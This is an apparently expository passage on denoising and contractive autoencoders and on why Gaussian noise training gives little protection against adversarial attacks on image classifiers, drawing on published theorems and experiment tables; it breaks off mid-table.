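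Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, measured the remainder that the derivation neglects. They added noise to the input and every hidden layer of six-layer networks, with variances from 0.1 to 4. The Jacobian term was larger than the remainder for every random initialization they tried and stayed larger for the first 100 training steps. This is encouraging, but the remainder could still be substantial, and 100 steps is very early in training. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, show that the quality of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally. For masking noise, which sets random entries to zero, *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) finds that the Taylor series doesn't converge in the regression models it studies. The derivation is therefore a good guide for small Gaussian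 noise but not for masking noise.

### Copying against ignoring the noise

Copying the input makes the clean reconstruction error zero but incurs the full Jacobian penalty. A constant output has no Jacobian penalty, but its reconstruction error is at least the total variance of the data. Training has to balance the two terms, and the balance can differ between directions in the input space.

In the linear case, multiplying the component along a principal direction of variance $v$ by a factor $a$ adds $(1-a)^2 v + \sigma^2 a^2$ to the loss. This is smallest at $a = v/(v+\sigma^2)$, the same factor that Tweedie's formula gave.

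The contractive autoencoder makes this trade-off explicit. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, train on clean inputs and add a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian alone:

$$\sum_{x} \Big( L\big(x,\, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda\, \|J_f(x)\|_F^2 \Big).$$

$L$ is the reconstruction loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without $L$, the best encoder would give every input the same code. The decoder has to tell neighbouring examples apart to reconstruct them, so the encoder must stay sensitive to the directions in which the training data vary.

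For a layer of sigmoid units, which squash their input to a number $h_j$ between 0 and 1, the penalty has a simple form:

$$\|J_f(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_j \big(h_j(1-h_j)\big)^2\, \|w_j\|^2.$$

The vector $w_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$. The encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights or by pushing unit activations towards 0 or 1, where their slope is close to 0. A unit at 0.5 has a slope of 0.25, and a unit at 0.99 has a slope of about 0.01. In the contractive autoencoder that Rifai and colleagues trained on MNIST, 86% of unit activations were below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 18% in a Gaussian denoising autoencoder.

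### The penalty covers the product

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the reconstruction is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's:

$$J_r(x) = J_g(f(x))\, J_f(x).$$

Denoising with small noise penalises this product. The product can be small because the encoder is insensitive, because the decoder is, or because both are somewhat insensitive. Rifai and colleagues used this point to argue for their own method, since people who want features usually discard the decoder.

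A linear example shows how the encoder and decoder can each do part of the shrinking. Rifai and colleagues used tied weights, meaning that the decoder's matrix is the transpose of the encoder's. If the encoder multiplies a principal direction by $s$, the decoder multiplies it by $s$ again, so the reconstruction factor is $s^2$. With a noise variance of $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a data variance of 0.01 in that direction, the best reconstruction factor is about 0.01, so $s$ is about 0.1. A perturbation in that direction therefore shrinks a hundredfold in the output but only tenfold in the features.

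Tied weights also prevent the contractive penalty from being lowered just by rescaling the weights. With a linear encoder and separate weights, we could divide the features by 100 and multiply the decoder's weights by 100. The reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would fall by a factor of 10,000, but the features would be no more stable relative to their own size.

Rifai and colleagues measured the encoder's Jacobian in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, then used each encoder to initialize a classifier. They did this on MNIST and on a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

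| Training method | Encoder Jacobian, MNIST ($10^{-4}$) | Test error, MNIST | Encoder Jacobian, CIFAR ($10^{-5}$) | Test error, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 0.73 | 1.14% | 2.40 | 47.86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian | 0.86 | 1.18% | 4.94 | 54.81% |
| Denoising, masking | 7.87 | 1.57% | 4.85 | 49.03% |
| Weight decay | 5.00 | 1.68% | 34.9 | 55.03% |
| Plain autoencoder | 17.5 | 1.78% | 44.9 | 55.47% |

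Gaussian denoising made the encoder about 20 times less sensitive than plain training did on MNIST, and 9 times less sensitive on CIFAR, even though the loss doesn't require a less sensitive encoder. But all these networks had tied weights, which make it hard for the decoder to reduce the reconstruction's sensitivity on its own. The researchers also chose each method's settings for the best classification, so these figures don't compare the methods at equal noise or equal reconstruction error.

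Shrinking all the features uniformly would also give a smaller Jacobian, so Rifai and colleagues compared distances between pairs of inputs with distances between their features. In the contractive autoencoder, the features squeezed nearby points together more than moderately distant ones, which uniform shrinking can't do. In most of the other models, though not the Gaussian denoiser, the squeezing only got stronger with distance.

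### An argument that clean outputs mean stable features

*Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that denoising leads to noise-invariant features. The paper studies noisy image modelling, a way of pretraining large vision networks that is essentially a denoising autoencoder with Gaussian noise. Training minimizes $\mathcal{D}(g(f(x')), x)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between images.

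Assume, they say, that some other decoder $g'$ can nearly recover a clean image from its features, so that $g'(f(x)) \approx x$. Then we can replace the target $x$ in the loss by $g'(f(x))$. Next, define a new measure that compares two codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ after decoding them:

$$\mathcal{D}'(z_1, z_2) = \mathcal{D}\big(g(z_1),\, g'(z_2)\big).$$

The loss becomes $\mathcal{D}'(f(x'), f(x))$, which looks like a distance between the features of the noisy image and those of the clean one. You et al. conclude that minimizing it should make the features noise-invariant.

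The algebra is fine, but $\mathcal{D}'$ measures the distance between two images produced by different decoders, which isn't an ordinary distance between features. If $g$ ignores part of the code, that part can change by any amount without affecting $\mathcal{D}'$. The assumption about $g'$ doesn't help, because it only requires the features of a clean image to retain enough information to rebuild it, and an encoder that copies its input meets that requirement perfectly.

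You and colleagues' proposed defence against attacks doesn't depend on this argument, because it keeps the decoder and classifies the restored image.

### The counterexample in numbers

Suppose the clean data lie along a long stretch of the horizontal axis in the plane, spread out evenly, and the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$. Away from the ends, the best denoiser keeps the horizontal coordinate and sets the vertical one to zero. Now take the clean point $(3, 0)$ and the noisy copy $(3.08, -0.12)$. Three networks can produce the best output, $(3.08, 0)$:

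| Encoder | Code of the noisy point | Decoder | Squared output error | Squared distance between clean and noisy codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the vertical coordinate to zero | $(3.08, 0)$ | Copies the code | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Copies the input | $(3.08, -0.12)$ | Sets the second entry to zero | 0.0064 | 0.0208 |
| Multiplies the vertical coordinate by 1,000 | $(3.08, -120)$ | Sets the second entry to zero | 0.0064 | about 14,400 |

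The three networks compute the same reconstruction for every input, so they have the same loss, which is the lowest possible. No amount of extra data or training would favour the stable encoder over the others. The copying encoder passes on all the noise, and the last encoder makes the vertical part a thousand times larger, but $\mathcal{D}'$ for this point is 0.0064 with all three encoders.

This matters if we train a linear classifier on the features by gradient descent, using only clean data. The second entry of the code is always zero on that data, so the classifier's weight on it never receives a gradient and keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.05, the noisy point above shifts the class score by $-6$ with the amplifying encoder, a problem that testing on clean data would not reveal.

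Training from ordinary small starting weights may be unlikely to produce such an extreme encoder. But Rifai and colleagues took their measurements on small networks with tied weights, and a large encoder with a separate, powerful decoder may behave differently.

### Making the encoder do the work

A narrow code removes some of the freedom. If the code in the example holds only one number and the encoder is linear, the encoder has to output something like $x'_1 + b x'_2$, where $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Any non-zero $b$ mixes vertical noise into the only number the decoder receives and raises the reconstruction error, so the best choice is $b = 0$, which means the encoder itself has to discard the vertical noise.

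The features still contain the horizontal noise, and their overall scale remains unconstrained. A sufficiently irregular encoder could also get around the limit, since one real number can store two by interleaving their digits. So a narrow code helps most when the encoder is fairly smooth.

Restricting the decoder works differently. Suppose that it never reduces the distance between two codes to less than a fraction $c$ of what it was:

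$$\|g(z_1) - g(z_2)\| \geq c\, \|z_1 - z_2\|.$$

If, for some $c > 0$, the reconstruction always moves at least $c$ times as far as the features, then a stable reconstruction implies stable features, because the features can move at most $1/c$ times as far. The decoders that set the second entry to zero violate this condition for every $c > 0$. Tied weights help for a similar reason. In a linear autoencoder with tied weights, any input change that alters the features also alters the reconstruction.

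A linear decoder with its own weights can still ignore an entry. But it can't do non-linear denoising, such as setting small values to zero and keeping large ones, so the encoder has to do it. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found an effect of this kind in autoencoders with a linear decoder and 10,000 hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The more Gaussian noise they added to the input, the fewer units were active for any one image.

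A unit well below its threshold outputs zero with or without the noise, while an active unit passes the noise on. Training therefore favours units that are off by default and switch on strongly for a few distinctive patterns. Bricken and colleagues report that penalising the Jacobian alone didn't produce this sparsity. For a ReLU unit, the Jacobian at the clean input depends on whether the unit is on or off but not on how close it is to switching, so the small-noise formula misses part of the noise's effect.

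Bricken and colleagues saw the same trend in other networks, including small GPT-2 language models with noise added before the MLP layers. At $\sigma = 3$, the share of active units in the second of these layers fell from 18% to 2%, and the models stayed sparse after the noise was removed. In some of their deeper image networks, though, the apparent sparsity came from dead units, which never switched on for any input. They claim robustness only to random noise, because sparsity and noise can make gradient-based attacks fail without making a network safe.

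Adding noise to the code itself is a less direct remedy than it seems. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, work out the effect for a linear decoder with weight matrix $W'$. If $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_h^2$ per entry, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|g(h + \eta) - x\|^2 = \|g(h) - x\|^2 + \sigma_h^2\, \|W'\|_F^2.$$

This is exact, and the penalty involves only the decoder's weights. Camuto and colleagues derive the general version, in which small noise at any layer penalizes the Jacobian from that layer to the output. Noise on the code therefore makes the decoder less sensitive to the code, but does not directly make the code less sensitive to the input. It can even make the code more sensitive to the input. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise only in front of deeper layers, the networks learned very large weights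 before that point, which made the activations so large that the noise hardly mattered.

The remedy works if something also limits the size of the code. In the line example, a large second entry would then use up part of the allowed size without helping the decoder, so the best encoder would set it to zero and use all of the allowed size to make the first entry stand out from the noise. The noise also provides a scale for judging stability. If noise is still added when the model is in use, shifting the code by a tenth of $\sigma_h$ can change the probability of any later outcome by at most 4 percentage points, according to a bound in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021).

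The results with code noise are mixed. When Poole and colleagues trained denoising autoencoders on patches of natural images, randomly zeroing half of the code's entries reduced the reconstruction error from 3.2 to 2.5. On MNIST, the same kind of noise at a tuned level cut a classifier's test errors from 145 to 138, but Gaussian noise on the code raised them to 159. Poole and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise on the code "simply does weight decay", as the formula predicts. They didn't measure whether the features became more stable.

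The most direct remedy is to put the features themselves in the loss, by adding a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x + \varepsilon) - f(x)\|^2.$$

For small noise, this is approximately the contractive penalty, $\sigma^2\|J_f(x)\|_F^2$. With larger noise, it also compares features farther from the training point, where a small Jacobian at that point doesn't guarantee that the features stay similar. In the line example, adding this penalty gives the stable encoder a lower loss than the other two. As before, the reconstruction loss is needed to stop the encoder from giving every input the same code, and tied weights or normalized features are needed to stop it from just shrinking the codes. A contrastive loss, like the one Heydari and colleagues use for sentences, also guards against identical codes. The penalty still averages over random noise, so a feature can have a small penalty and remain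 very sensitive in a few directions.

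## Why random noise misses the attacker's direction

An attacker needs only one direction in which a network is very sensitive, and random noise in high dimensions rarely points along it. The geometry is simplest for a linear classifier.

### A flat boundary in 768 dimensions

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by its sign. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where the score is zero. Let $a$ be the distance from an input $x$ to this surface, and let $u$ be the unit vector from $x$ toward the nearest point on it. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the class only if $u \cdot \delta > a$. Movement parallel to the boundary does not change the score, so the shortest successful attack is a step along $u$ that is just longer than $a$.

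The squared length of a vector is the sum of its $d$ squared components along perpendicular axes, and we can choose $u$ as one of the axes. If the vector has length $\ell$ and a random direction, each component has the same average square, $\ell^2/d$, so the component along $u$ has a typical size of $\ell/\sqrt{d}$. To move a distance $a$ towards the boundary, a random vector therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer than a vector pointing along $u$.

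The BERT vectors in Heydari and colleagues' work have $d = 768$ dimensions, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 27.7. If the boundary is at distance 1, a random vector needs a length of about 28. Even at that length, it crosses the boundary in only about 16% of draws, because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and many of the others fall short.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per entry, the component along $u$ is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the chance of an error is

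$$\mu = \Phi(-a/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. If $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise has a length of about $0.25 \times 27.7 = 6.9$, nearly seven times the distance to the boundary. But the boundary is four standard deviations away along $u$, so the noise causes an error only about 3 times in 100,000. A step of length 1.01 along $u$ causes one every time. Someone who tested this input with 1,000 noisy copies would have a 97% chance of seeing no error at all.

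### Average and worst sensitivity

Features behave in the same way. For a small perturbation $\delta$, they change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian. Its singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ are the factors by which it stretches perturbations along a set of perpendicular input directions. A random vector $v$ of length 1 has an average squared component of $1/d$ in each of these directions, so

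$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}{d} = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{d}, \qquad \max_{\|v\|=1} \|Jv\| = s_1.$$

Suppose one singular value is 10 and the rest are 0. In 768 dimensions, random noise typically changes the features by $10/27.7 = 0.36$ per unit of noise, while a step aimed along the one sensitive direction changes them by 10 per unit.

A different encoder might have 768 singular values of 0.36. Random noise typically changes its features by the same amount, but no attacker can change them by more than 0.36 times the size of the perturbation. If we penalise the features' response to noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, the penalty $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$ is 6.25 for both encoders.

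Noise training does discourage the large singular value, since reducing it from 10 to 1 would cut the penalty from 6.25 to 0.06. And because $s_1$ can't exceed $\|J\|_F$, a small enough penalty also limits the worst case. But this limit is weak. To guarantee from the penalty alone that no direction has a sensitivity above 0.36, we would have to reduce the typical change to 0.013. One dangerous direction can also be a small part of the total penalty, which is 48 for a network that copies all 768 entries.

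### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so the calculation for a flat one might not apply. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root factor still holds, up to constants, if the boundary is flat enough. They measured curvature by the size of the balls that fit against the boundary from either side. A ball of any size fits against a flat boundary, but the more sharply a boundary bends, the smaller the ball must be.

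Their theorem covers a mixture of random and adversarial noise. Choose $m$ directions at random and let an attacker search for the shortest successful perturbation $r_m$ that combines only those directions. If $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation with no restriction, then

$$\|r_m\| \approx \sqrt{d/m}\; \|r^*\|.$$

With $m = d$ this is an ordinary attack, and with $m = 1$ the attacker can only move along one random line. In between, the length of the perturbation needed scales as $\sqrt{d/m}$, so in 768 dimensions an attacker who controls 8 random directions needs a perturbation only about 10 times longer than the shortest one that works. To illustrate this, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation from faint, overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding it to a picture caused no visible change, but the network classified the result as a pineapple.

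The approximation is good when $m$ is large and poor for a single line. For a flat boundary and two classes, the theorem guarantees with at least 70% probability that the length needed along a random line is between 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|$. The range is wide because some lines run nearly parallel to the boundary and reach it very far away. The median is about 1.5 times $\sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|$.

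The flatness condition is also demanding. For $m = d/100$, the balls must have a radius at least 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring its curvature, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The slices looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of several classes met.

Their measurements support the formula better than the slices do. For small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet, they divided the measured length of the shortest perturbation by the predicted length. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as $m$ fell from $d$ to $d/100$. They did not report this ratio for $m = 1$, so the evidence for purely random noise is mainly the theorem and a sample image.

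### Accurate, stable and easy to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that a classifier can be accurate, stable under random noise and easy to attack, all with high probability. In their main model, the data come from two balls of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. The centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the classifier is the flat surface halfway between them. If the data are spread evenly within each ball, their theorems give these bounds:

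$$P(\text{error on clean data}) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \varepsilon^2)^{d/2},$$

$$P(\text{no attack of length } \ell \text{ works}) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\ell - \varepsilon)^2\big)^{d/2},$$

$$P(\text{random noise of length up to } \ell \text{ causes an error}) \leq \left(1 - \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\ell}\Big)^2\right)^{d/2}.$$

For $d = 3{,}072$ (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\ell = 0.2$, the classifier makes at most 1 error in 10 million clean inputs. All but 1 in 10 million inputs have a successful attack of length 0.2, but random noise of up to the same length causes an error at most about 2 times in 100,000.

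The classifier is very accurate even though the balls have radius 1 and their centres are only 0.2 apart, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Measured along the line between the centres, a typical data point is within about 0.02 of its own centre, so it is on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.1 away from it. An attack can therefore easily move nearly any point across the boundary, while random noise is unlikely to do so.

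The attacker doesn't have to search for the direction, because in this model the gradient of the loss points along the shortest route to the boundary. A perturbation that moves one input well across the boundary also works on nearly every other input of the same class. Sutton and colleagues extend their bounds to other data distributions and to boundaries that bend gently around a flat surface.

They also found that random noise does expose the weakness when the two classes are halves of a single ball with no gap between them. In $d$ dimensions, a typical point is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from the boundary. Noise of length 1 moves the point by about the same distance perpendicular to the boundary, so it causes errors about a quarter of the time in any high dimension. In the two-ball model, typical points stay a fixed distance from the boundary as the dimension grows, so random noise becomes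 less likely to cross this margin and reveal the weakness. The margin does protect against attacks shorter than itself.

To test this on real networks, Sutton and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each correctly classified image by moving along the loss gradient, up to a length of 5. On average, this changed the answer for 79% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images. For a typical pair of classes, perturbations 5 times as long as the successful attack caused at least one error for only 2.6% of the images. At 10 times the length, this rose to 41%.

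They also trained networks on noisy images, using nine of the class pairs. Averaging their results for the weakest noise over the nine pairs gives:

| Training noise | Test accuracy | Correctly classified test images open to attack | Mean length of the shortest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Up to 0.1 on each entry | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Up to 3.2 in total length | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |

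Training on noise didn't make the networks harder to attack, and the successful attacks became shorter. The boundary may not have moved closer, though. Each attack followed only the gradient at the clean image, so its length is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and noise training may have made that gradient a better guide. With stronger noise, the successful attacks became longer, but accuracy dropped considerably. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable images may have become misclassified, which would remove them from the count.

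### What errors in noise reveal

Ford and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from the same geometry. In Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, the starting point is the error formula for a flat boundary, solved for the distance:

$$a = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

We can calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate $\mu$ in noise of strength $\sigma$. For example, if the error rate is 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. On this view, we should expect adversarial examples from a classifier that makes some mistakes in noise, and they don't require a strangely shaped boundary.

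By this formula, doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 at the same $\sigma$ requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about 2 in a million, and tripling it requires an error rate of about 1.5 in a trillion. Once a network makes errors on only 1% of noisy images, further training can raise its accuracy in noise by at most one percentage point, even though the distance could still grow several times over.

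Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for a boundary of any shape, if the error rate in noise is $\mu$ and below one half, at least half of the noisy images are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary puts the errors as far away as that error rate allows. However, this distance is measured from the noisy images, so a curved boundary could still leave the clean image farther from an error than a flat one would, or closer.

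The flat-boundary formula was tested on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, the noise level that gave an error rate of 1% was measured, and then projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps, was used to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. For one ImageNet picture, the formula predicted that the nearest error of a particular class would be at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

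One of the CIFAR-10 networks was trained adversarially, meaning that the training program attacked each image and trained the network on the result. This network deviated most from the line, with errors farther away than its error rate in noise would predict. Ford and colleagues also examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that did not fit the pattern at all. It resisted small perturbations but classified only 78% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. They attribute this to strongly non-linear behavior, because the network had apparently learned to threshold the pixels.

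Their figures for noise training show how far networks were from the required error rates. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at each of several noise levels and tested it at the same level:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The networks classified noisy versions of the training images almost perfectly, but did less well on noisy versions of new images. The errors came from many images, not just a few difficult ones. With a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. If the decision boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

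Ford and colleagues report that training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both increased the average distance to the nearest error, but adversarial training increased it more. Noise training mainly improved performance on noisy inputs, and they describe its gain in adversarial robustness as moderate.

Noise training also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, from 86% for the ordinary network to 19% for one trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.1$. Even protection against random noise can depend on the type of noise used in training. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) found in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* that training on Gaussian noise helped less against impulsive noise, which has occasional very large values, than training on impulsive noise did.

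### How far the two views conflict

Sutton and colleagues say that random noise almost never reveals an adversarial weakness in high dimensions, while Ford and colleagues say that a model's errors on noisy inputs show how close the decision boundary is. Much of the disagreement arises because, as the dimension grows, Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise while Ford and colleagues fix its size per entry. The table gives the error rate in each case for a flat boundary at distance 1.

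| Dimension $d$ | Error rate with total length fixed at 6.9 | Error rate with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.25 | Length of noise with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 16% | 0.003% | 1.7 |
| 192 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 3.5 |
| 768 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 6.9 |
| 3,072 | less than 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.003% | 13.9 |

If the total length of the noise vector is fixed, each entry receives less noise as the dimension grows, and errors nearly disappear. If $\sigma$ is fixed instead, the same formula gives a constant error rate, while the noise vector grows longer relative to the attack.

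We can apply Ford and colleagues' formula to one of the images that Sutton and colleagues print, a cat that the classifier labelled an aeroplane after their gradient attack added a perturbation of length 1.94. Random noise 10 times as long caused an error in 83 of 2,000 draws. That noise has a $\sigma$ of about 0.35, so if the boundary is flat, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.61, less than a third of the attack's length. Either a better attack would have found a closer error, or the boundary is noticeably curved. In both cases, the errors under noise were a useful warning about this image.

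But finding no errors under noise would have been weak evidence of safety. If 2,000 draws produce no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.15%, which for a flat boundary means the input is at least about $3\sigma$ from the boundary. A million draws without an error would raise this distance to only about $4.5\sigma$, while a typical noise vector in 3,072 dimensions is about $55\sigma$ long. Errors under noise therefore suggest that an attack will succeed, but finding none in a test of practical size is only weak evidence against attacks much shorter than the noise. Randomized smoothing uses a similar formula to guarantee robustness, but only for a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

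Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit from noise training, but Sutton and colleagues found none. Differences between their experiments could explain this. Ford and colleagues used larger networks and a stronger attack, and drew a new noise level between zero and a maximum for each training image, so their networks also trained on nearly clean images. Sutton and colleagues always added noise of about the same length. Ford and colleagues' evidence on distance is better because their attack took many steps. Neither group found that noise training came close to removing the weakness.

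Ford and colleagues also propose checking defences by measuring accuracy under Gaussian noise. They tested several published defences that had turned out to obstruct the attacker's gradients without removing the nearby errors. None of them, including one that used a denoiser, improved accuracy under noise, as we would expect if the boundary hadn't moved. Failing this check is a bad sign for a defence, but the MNIST network shows that failure isn't conclusive.

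### Later tests

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old, but newer ones show the same gap. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, measured how often networks withstand random perturbations and how accurate they remain under PGD. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, they report:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Random perturbations withstood | Accuracy under PGD |
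|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 49.8% | 0.00% |
| On one-step attacks | 87.2% | 88.9% | 0.01% |
| On PGD attacks | 82.0% | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Their own method | 82.4% | 95.5% | 32.5% |

The random perturbations have a scale of 0.1, the smallest reported. The share of perturbations that the network withstands can exceed its clean accuracy, so it presumably counts only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation.

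Training on one-step attacks raised resistance to random perturbations from 50% to 89% without any real gain under PGD. The last two networks are almost equal under random perturbations but 13 percentage points apart under attack. An average score under random noise is therefore a poor way to rank networks by their resistance to attack. This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' formula, which applies to one image at a time, because two networks can have the same average error rate but distribute the errors differently over the images. None of these networks was trained on plain random noise, but Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang, Webb and Rainforth in which such training improved resistance to random noise and left the networks with almost no resistance to worst-case perturbations.

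Some training methods deliberately give less weight to the most extreme attacks, which makes sense if nobody is trying to cause errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues that adversarial training is often too conservative, and proposes a compromise between average and worst-case performance. That compromise may suit a camera with a noisy sensor, but it is risky for a content filter that people are trying to get around, because they will look for the rare perturbations it allows.

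Another option is to change the shape of the noise. If the noise covers only $m$ directions and the attacker's direction is among them, a random vector has to be about $\sqrt{m}$ times longer than the aimed one, instead of $\sqrt{d}$ times. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests a related idea by matching the injected noise to how a network's activations vary when its input images change. Noise modelled on the response to attacked images gave robustness comparable to noise modelled on the response to images with Gaussian noise, particularly against attackers with full access to the network, though the Gaussian version did slightly worse against small attacks. This suggests that Gaussian noise can help identify sensitive directions once a network has amplified it, even though very little of the original noise points along any one of them.

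## Experiments on images

We can see the effect of denoising training by comparing two networks that differ only in the noise or the training task. Vincent and colleagues did this in 2008, counting errors on ordinary test images. Later groups also tested networks against attacks.

### Stacked denoising autoencoders

Vincent and colleagues built classifiers with three hidden layers. They trained each layer as a denoising autoencoder on the output of the layer below, then trained the whole stack to classify uncorrupted images. For comparison, they built another stack the same way but without masking any pixels, which amounts to ordinary autoencoder training.

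The eight problems used images of 28 × 28 pixels, with at most 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images each. In a larger set of experiments in 2010, Vincent and colleagues reported these error rates:

| Problem | Ordinary autoencoders | Denoising autoencoders | Pixels masked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.46% | 2.84% | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30% | 9.53% | 25% |
| Digits on random pixels | 11.28% | 10.30% | 40% |
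| Digits on image patches | 23.00% | 16.68% | 25% |
| Rotated digits on image patches | 51.93% | 43.76% | 25% |
| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.41% | 1.99% | 10% |
| Rectangles on image patches | 24.05% | 21.59% | 25% |
| Convex or concave shapes | 18.41% | 19.06% | 10% |

Denoising gave fewer errors on seven of the eight problems, and the difference on the eighth was within the margin of error. Denoising had one more setting to tune, the masking level, which the team chose for each problem using separate validation images. The extra tuning probably matters little, because on the hardest problem a wide range of masking levels did better than no masking.

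To test whether the gain came simply from exposing the network to noise, Vincent and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders on noisy images, without training them to restore the clean ones. This sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt. Denoising gave clearly lower error over a large range of noise levels, so the clean target matters.

The digits on random pixels come closest to a test of robustness to noise, and here denoising did worse than an older method. A deep belief network, a stack of simple probabilistic models trained layer by layer, had an error rate of only 6.73%. Vincent and colleagues explain that those models assume independent pixel noise and naturally leave it out of their features. The denoising autoencoder lacks this advantage because its "clean" target includes the random background, which it has to reproduce as well as it can.

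The features themselves also improved. A linear classifier had an error rate of 5.33% on MNIST with raw pixels and 1.20% with the third layer's features, even though nobody had adjusted those features for classification. When the layers had random weights instead, the error rate rose from layer to layer.

Each unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a picture, called a filter, that shows what the unit detects. When the network was trained on uncorrupted digits, most filters looked like random grey patches. With 25% or 50% of the pixels masked, more filters looked like pen strokes or loops, and they covered larger areas. This makes sense because when many neighbouring pixels are missing, the network has to use evidence from farther away.

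On patches of natural images, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ produced filters that detect edges. Vincent and colleagues also tried ten strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but none produced such filters. Strong noise therefore does more than keep the weights small. But the team never compared the features of an image with those of a perturbed copy, so these experiments don't show how stable the features are.

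### Replacing masks with noise

Masked image modelling is still a common way to train vision networks. Engineers hide patches of an image, train an encoder and decoder to fill them in, then discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder as a classifier. You et al. replaced the masks with Gaussian noise and kept the rest of the method almost unchanged, so their experiment directly tests whether learning to remove noise gives a more robust encoder.

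The experiments used ViT-Base, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens, and ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images. Each network was pretrained for 800 passes over the data and fine-tuned for 100 more. Besides the type of corruption, the masking and noise setups differed in two small ways. The masking loss counts only the hidden patches, while the noise loss counts the whole image. The share of masked patches was also fixed, while the noise level varied at random around an average of 75 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

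The attacker could see the network's weights and change every pixel value by up to 4/255. You and colleagues tried one gradient step, ten steps of PGD, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. These are their results for MAE, one of the two masking methods they modified:

| Pretraining task | Noise added for cleaning at test time | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
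|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in masks | No cleaning | 83.05% | 28.29% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
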